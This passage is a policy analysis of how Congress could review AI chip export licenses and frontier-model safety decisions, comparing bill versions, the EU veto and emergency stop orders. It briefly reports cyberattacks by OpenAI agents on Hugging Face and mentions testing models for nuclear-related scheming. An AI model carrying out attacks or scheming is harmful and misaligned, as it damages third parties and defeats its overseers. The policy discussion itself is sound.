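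The committees would get the analysis behind each certification, possibly with a separate technical assessment from the Director of National Intelligence. This second opinion could help members a good deal, but it would come from an official who works for the president, whereas an independent commission judged the uranium shipment to Tarapur.

Neither committee could stop a sale. Congress would have to enact a joint resolution within the 30 calendar days, including any recesses. The Constitution gives a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure. If the president used all ten and then vetoed the resolution, Congress would have less than three weeks in total to pass it and override the veto. Congress could still pass a law after the deadline, but the chips might already be in China.

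The bill uses the Senate's fast-track rules for arms sales. It also has the same weakness as arms sale review in the House, where the responsible committee could block a resolution by not acting on it.

### How the review clause changed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill in January 2026, according to w.media's *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act* (2026). In April, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced their own version with two more sponsors from each party. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes the review as a 30-day notification.

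The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) keeps the waiting period and doubles it for applications that Commerce files between July 10 and September 7, when members are often away. But its review clause does not provide for a resolution of disapproval, so opponents would have to pass an ordinary law, with no special rules to get them a vote.

Mast offered a third version in June, as an amendment to the House's annual defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) restored the resolution but left the fast-track rules out of the review clause. The clause also appears to contain a drafting mistake. In summer the wait would be 60 days, but a resolution would count only if Congress enacted it in the first 30, which could fall almost entirely within the recess. The mistake matters less than it seems, because without fast-track rules the resolution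 adds almost nothing to Congress's ordinary power to pass a law.

| Version | Wait before a license | How Congress could block it | The most powerful chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, December 2025 | 30 days | Joint resolution, with fast-track rules | No separate ban |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | 30 days, or 60 in summer | Ordinary law | Banned, with no end date |
| Mast's amendment, June 2026 | 30 days, or 60 in summer | Joint resolution, without fast-track rules | Banned, with no end date |
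| Negotiated defense bill, December 2026, in Banks's summary | None mentioned | None mentioned | Banned for at least 18 months |

By July, Banks had got a version into the Senate's defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). China's government denounced the plan to add this and other chip controls, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, was the last legislator whose approval the sponsors needed. He agreed on December 3, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text, which both chambers still had to pass.

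WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026) includes Banks's summary of that text. Before licensing less advanced chips, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not undermine American supply, break existing controls or give unauthorized people remote access to the chips. Banks mentions no waiting period or vote in the summary. Without a waiting period, Congress could receive the certification on the same day that Commerce issued the license.

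The defense bill may still restrict exports more than Mast's original would have, because a ban stops a sale without Congress having to win a vote or override a veto. Sponsors who care mainly about keeping the best chips out of China may be better off with the ban. But they would give up most of Congress's say over less advanced chips, including the H200, whose sale to China prompted the bill.

The 18-month limit also works against Congress, unlike an expiry date on a president's power, because Congress must pass a new bill to keep the restriction and the president can veto it. The Senate bill of April had no end date, but it would have let Commerce change the technical limits two years after sending Congress a strategy for AI competition with China. Commerce would have needed a majority vote of an interagency committee and 30 days' consultation with the two congressional committees, though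 not their consent.

Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, proposed a much stronger rule in August 2025. According to congress.wiki, his bill would block each shipment of advanced chips to China until Congress passed a joint resolution allowing it, with narrow exceptions such as humanitarian uses. Congress found that kind of rule unworkable for deportation cases because there were thousands of them. Supporters of a near-total ban might not mind if Congress rarely approved a shipment, but banning the chips outright would be more honest.

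Congress can also influence chip policy without a veto. In 2025 the Senate passed another of Banks's proposals, which would give American companies the first chance to buy advanced chips. Banks says the administration included the proposal's main principles in its January 2026 rule on H200 exports. He is claiming credit for his own bill, but his account is consistent with what has happened in arms sales, where pressure from members has sometimes changed a deal they could not block.

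### Who would decide under the safety bills

Chip controls do little about the models that American companies build. Several other proposals would address those models, and some would require federal decisions, without which a committee would have nothing to review.

The most sweeping proposal is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would ban AI that exceeds human thinking across many fields or could destroy humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. Once the rules were in place, companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get the department's final approval before releasing it to the public.

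The department would therefore decide, with advice from a scientific board. Roll Call's account mentions no role for congressional committees in these decisions. Only a new law could lift the ban on superintelligence, but the department could end the pause by issuing its rules. A president who wanted faster development could appoint a department head who would write weak rules.

Congress could object to those rules under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, generally delays major ones by at least 60 days, and lets Congress cancel a rule by joint resolution. But the president can veto the resolution, and the act doesn't cover a decision about a single company's model. Sponsors who worry about a weak department could put the minimum safety standards in the bill itself.

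The ATOMIC Act is much narrower. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, want the Energy Department's national laboratories to test large developers' models for nuclear risks before the public can use them. According to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026), the risks include helping someone build a nuclear weapon, generating restricted data, and scheming that involves weapons or nuclear facilities. The bill would apply to developers that have invested $2 billion in AI over five years or used a very large amount of computing power.

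An aide to Maloy told the Deseret News, "That's not putting guardrails on it." By that account, the laboratories would find out what a model could do, but the company would still decide whether to release it. Even so, the bill would suit a committee with a right to information. Los Alamos and Livermore, which lent experts to the Joint Committee for its NATO inspections, are now Energy Department laboratories. Congress could require the department to send the committee their test results.

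The FRONTIER Act would produce information about a wider range of dangers. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the original bill as requiring developers of the most powerful systems to be open about risks, accept independent safety reviews and report dangerous incidents to the government. It does not mention any duty to pass the reports on to Congress.

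A revised version of the FRONTIER Act adds orders requiring companies to correct risks. An order is easier to oversee than a voluntary promise because an official has to decide whether to issue it, how long the company has to comply, and when the problem is fixed. The last decision most needs review, because the company has a strong incentive to say it has complied and an agency under pressure may want to believe it. The outline of the SAFE AI Act goes further, with an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

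Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published an AI safety framework in October that leaves enforcement undecided. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that a federal standards agency would set safety standards for frontier models, and that the government and outside groups would test the models continuously. A committee aide said that penalties could be civil or criminal but that negotiators would have to settle them. Cantwell could add a duty to inform Congress at that stage, when it would take the sponsors little effort.

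### The European veto

In the European Union, legislators can block some AI rules without passing a law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change certain parts of the AI Act through measures called delegated acts. Article 97 of the act requires the Commission to notify the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, of each one. Either body can then stop the measure by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

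This veto applies to changes to the threshold for the most powerful models. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers of such models have extra duties, such as assessing dangers and reporting serious incidents. The Commission could, for example, raise the figure to 10<sup>26</sup>, the level at which the ATOMIC Act counts AI as advanced, if neither Parliament nor the Council objected. The presumption would then no longer cover models between the two figures.

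Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly allows the kind of one-chamber veto that the US Supreme Court struck down in *Chadha* because the Constitution did not provide for one. When an EU law delegates rulemaking to the Commission, it can give Parliament and the Council each the power to object. Objecting is fairly difficult, however. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, so absences count in the Commission's favor, and the Council needs a qualified majority, which takes account of both the number of countries and their populations. A parliamentary committee can propose an objection, but only the full Parliament can adopt it.

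Article 290 also covers only measures that apply generally, so neither Parliament nor the Council can veto a Commission request that a developer withdraw a particular model. This keeps politicians from judging individual companies, which was Justice Powell's concern in *Chadha*. American legislators can't copy the veto without amending the Constitution, but they can still review the general threshold themselves and leave officials to apply it to each model.

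### Can a review keep up with AI?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Congress could also require the government to approve that use, and give a committee 30 days in session to review each approval before it took effect.

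Thirty days in session usually take longer than a calendar month. The 90 days in session for the Saudi nuclear agreement were due to span 112 calendar days, and at that rate 30 would span about 37. If the government filed just before a five-week recess, the 30 days in session would span 65 calendar days.

AI would keep improving in the meantime. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, also from November 2026, METR estimated that time horizons double about every 3.6 months (110 days). At that rate, they would be 2<sup>*d*/110</sup> times as long after *d* days. The table starts from 27 hours because the best public models had time horizons of up to that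 length.

| Wait | Calendar days | Growth in time horizons | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days in session, at the Saudi agreement's rate | 37 | 26 percent | 34 hours |
| 30 days in session, with a five-week recess | 65 | 51 percent | 41 hours |
| Amodei's wait | 60 to 90 | 46 to 76 percent | 39 to 48 hours |
| EU objection period, without an extension | About 91 | 77 percent | 48 hours |
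| EU objection period, with an extension | About 183 | 217 percent | 86 hours |

If the committee's review and Amodei's wait started on the same day, the review would usually add no delay, though a recess could push it five days past the shorter version of the wait. Congress could prevent that by ending the review after 30 days in session or 60 calendar days, whichever came first. The committee would then have to be willing to meet during a recess.

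The growth figures describe the whole field. A model waiting for approval doesn't improve on its own, but its rivals may, and some may be in countries that don't require a wait. The trend is based mainly on software tasks and could slow down or speed up. Even so, it suggests that safety test results go out of date quickly, so a committee should ask when the agency ran its tests as well as what it found.

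Longer restrictions are harder to judge in advance. If the trend held for the 18 months of the chip ban, time horizons would double five times, from 27 hours to 864, or about five months of full-time work. Members who voted for the ban in December 2026 could hardly know whether it would still make sense when it ended. Congress could require a new assessment a few months before the ban expires, early enough to pass a new law.

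### Stopping a model in an emergency

A waiting period protects people when the danger lies in going ahead, as with an export or a more powerful model, but it could do harm when an agency needs to act quickly. Trahan's office says its September letter to House leaders followed cyberattacks by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agency that wanted to stop an attack like that could not wait 30 days, or even long enough to find a committee's members. Making the agency's order depend on the committee's consent would also be unlawful under *Chadha*.

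A law could instead let the agency act first and face review afterwards. The agency would stop the model at once and send the committee its evidence within 48 hours, including any disagreement among its experts. Members of both parties should receive this material at the same time. The order to stop the model would end after, say, 60 days unless the agency ran new tests and a named official signed a renewal. If renewal required Congress to pass a law, a filibuster could block it and allow a dangerous model back into use.

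The strongest objection is that presidents might abuse the power. They have repeatedly used emergency declarations to avoid the review of arms sales, and a president could use a stop order to punish a company that had criticized the administration. But an order to stop a model can usually be reversed, while weapons are hard to get back once they are sent. The company would also object loudly and could go to court, so Congress would hear about a bad order quickly. A court should be able to lift an unjustified order immediately, especially if hospitals or other essential services depended on the model.

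Congress would be much less likely to hear about an order that the agency should have issued but didn't. The company would have no reason to complain, and the public might not know there was a problem, as with the Fermi reactor in 1956. An AI law could require the agency to tell the committee whenever it rejected its own testers' recommendation to stop a model.

The waiting period could then apply to lifting the order. Before letting a dangerous model back into use, the agency would send the committee its evidence that the company had fixed the problem and wait perhaps ten days. During that time, the committee could question the testers, publish its objections and ask the agency to reconsider, but it could not forbid the restart.
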